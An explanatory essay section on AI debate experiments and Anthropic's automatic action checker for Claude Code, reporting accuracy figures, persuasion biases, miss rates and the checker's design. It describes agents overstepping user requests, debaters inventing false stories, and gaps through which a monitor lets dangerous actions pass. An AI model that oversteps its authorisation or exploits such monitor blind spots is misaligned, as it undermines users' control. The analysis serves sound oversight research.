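Two later trials used human judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), five experiments with 507 people covered little-known scientific and technological developments. The researchers arranged for about half of these judges to start with a false belief about the topic.

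| Human judges in | Accuracy with one advocate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 78% (60% unaided) | 88% (60% unaided) |
| Rahman, Issaka and colleagues | 60.0% (61.4% before) | 70.1% (63.2% before) |
| Carro and colleagues | 48.8% (51.3% before) | 57.6% (41.3% before) |

Debate was about 9 or 10 points ahead in all three. In Carro and colleagues' trial, the debate group happened to start with lower accuracy, so its improvement overstates debate's advantage.

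The COVID-19 trial also compared debate with a weak alternative, a single adviser that was wrong half the time. According to the trial's detailed results, people ended up right in 84% of sessions when the lone adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. On these figures, a lone adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time would have led to more correct answers than the debates did. Most useful agents are probably more reliable than that on routine work, so debate mainly protects against the cases in which a usually reliable agent is wrong. Those cases can be serious. Among people who began with the right answer and then faced a wrong lone adviser, only 49.3% kept it.

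### When the better arguer wins

A critic's objection helps only if the judge can tell whether it is sound. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this with AI judges on programming and logic problems. One model proposed an answer, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. Adding the critic helped in three of five model pairings. In those three, the share of wrong answers that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected about as many right answers as before.

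In the two pairings where debate did not help, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge also tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of checking it. This is a plausible explanation for why debate failed there, but five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

A single independent critique provided most of the benefit in these tests, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. That is encouraging for approval screens, because an approver has time to read one objection but not a long argument. She may need more help when she lacks the expertise to judge a proposal, since *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that an extra rebuttal was more useful to a weaker AI judge.

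If the judge cannot check the claims, the more skilful arguer can win even when it is wrong. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer was right. In their main tests, copies of the same model argued both sides, so differences in skill largely cancelled out. That would not happen if a powerful agent faced a weaker critic.

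In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 participants read debates about which suspect was guilty in a detective story. In most debates, the researchers had one side use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or repeated appeals to an early claim. These techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, whether or not it was right (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers had kept only debates in which the technique changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so arbitrary jargon might have less effect, though an agent that had learned from thousands of approvals might have more.

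Several judges can make such tricks less effective if they vote separately. In Carro and colleagues' trial, the majority verdict of small groups of people rose from 43.1% correct before the debate to 62.5% after it. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards added nothing. Discussion harmed some panels of AI judges, whom the researchers had given true or false beliefs. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6%. In panels of different models, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8%.

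### Checking the action without hearing the argument

An independent check can also avoid arguments. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes that a person accept an AI's claim only if it passes a series of checks, each with a known limit on how often a false claim passes. If that limit is 20%, a false claim passes three checks at most 0.8% of the time. The limit has to hold whatever happened in the earlier checks, because the AI's answers can influence which question comes next.

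Automatic checks on an agent's actions apply a looser version of this idea. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the check that did far better than human testers at stopping planted commands. It works in several steps:

1. Fixed rules allow actions that can do little harm, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project.
2. For anything else, a separate model works out what the action would do and compares it with lists of forbidden actions and exceptions, and with what the user asked for.
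3. If the model blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way.
4. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the software stops the agent and asks the user.

The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. The software removes everything the agent wrote to explain itself, so the agent cannot persuade the checker to allow a command. It also removes the contents of the web pages and files the agent read, so instructions planted in them cannot reach the checker directly. Because the checker and the agent see different information, they are less likely to make the same mistake, even if they are similar models.

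If a user asks the agent to cancel a job without naming it, a checker that can't see the agent's messages or tool results can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. It also can't catch an agent whose action looks harmless but whose reasoning reveals a bad purpose. Catching that takes a second monitor that reads the reasoning. But in Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's messages and tool results made the checker worse at catching actions that went beyond the request. It missed the fewest when it saw only the agent's commands, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

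The finished check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. With so few real cases, the true miss rate for them could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" some work does not authorise the agent to overwrite the work's history. Hiding the agent's argument from the checker does not solve this problem, because the ambiguity is in the user's words.

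### What is left for the person

With such a check in place, the person states the task, decides which systems to trust and which actions to forbid, and handles the cases the software refers to her. She no longer approves each action. Her original request matters more, because the check treats anything she did not authorise as forbidden.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the agent's actions is dangerous and the check performs as it did on the real cases. Out of 100,000 actions, it would block 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones. A person who reviewed only the blocked actions would find about one in six dangerous, which would give her much more reason to pay attention than reviewing everything would.

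But nobody would review the 17 dangerous actions that passed, and random spot checks would rarely find them among more than 99,000 harmless ones. Someone who inspected 1,000 of the allowed actions would have an 84% chance of finding none. Planted test actions are a better way to measure what the check misses.

This kind of check also does little to limit steering within the rules, since a budget of $80,000 doesn't break any of them. To counter that steering, the manager still needs her own first estimate or a second adviser with a different slant.

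### Who controls the check

One objection to automatic checks is that they give control to whoever built the check instead of returning it to the approver. Anthropic's design partly supports this objection. Users can edit the lists, but the company wrote the fixed instructions that determine how the checker interprets an action and what counts as consent. Turning the check on also suspends some broad permissions the user granted earlier.

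The company also decided how many dangerous actions to let through for the sake of fewer interruptions. The check's fast first stage blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the real cases of overstepping. A slower second stage reconsiders what the first one blocked, which cuts false alarms to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, using the first stage alone would stop about 10 more dangerous actions per 100,000 actions but raise about 8,100 more false alarms, or nearly 800 for each extra dangerous action stopped. Most programmers would refuse that trade, but a hospital whose agent can alter patient records might accept it.

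Still, the builder's control differs from the agent's. The builder sets the rules before any proposal exists and cannot adapt them to a tired approver or an approaching deadline. The rules are also easier to examine than a person's habits. Claude Code users can print the default lists, and a company can run the same planted actions through the check after every update. The check can only block actions, so its builder does not choose what the agent proposes.

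The objection is strongest when one company supplies both the agent and the check, because that company benefits from fewer interruptions and may build the same blind spots into both. An organisation with a lot at stake could get the check from a different supplier and choose for itself how many false alarms to tolerate.
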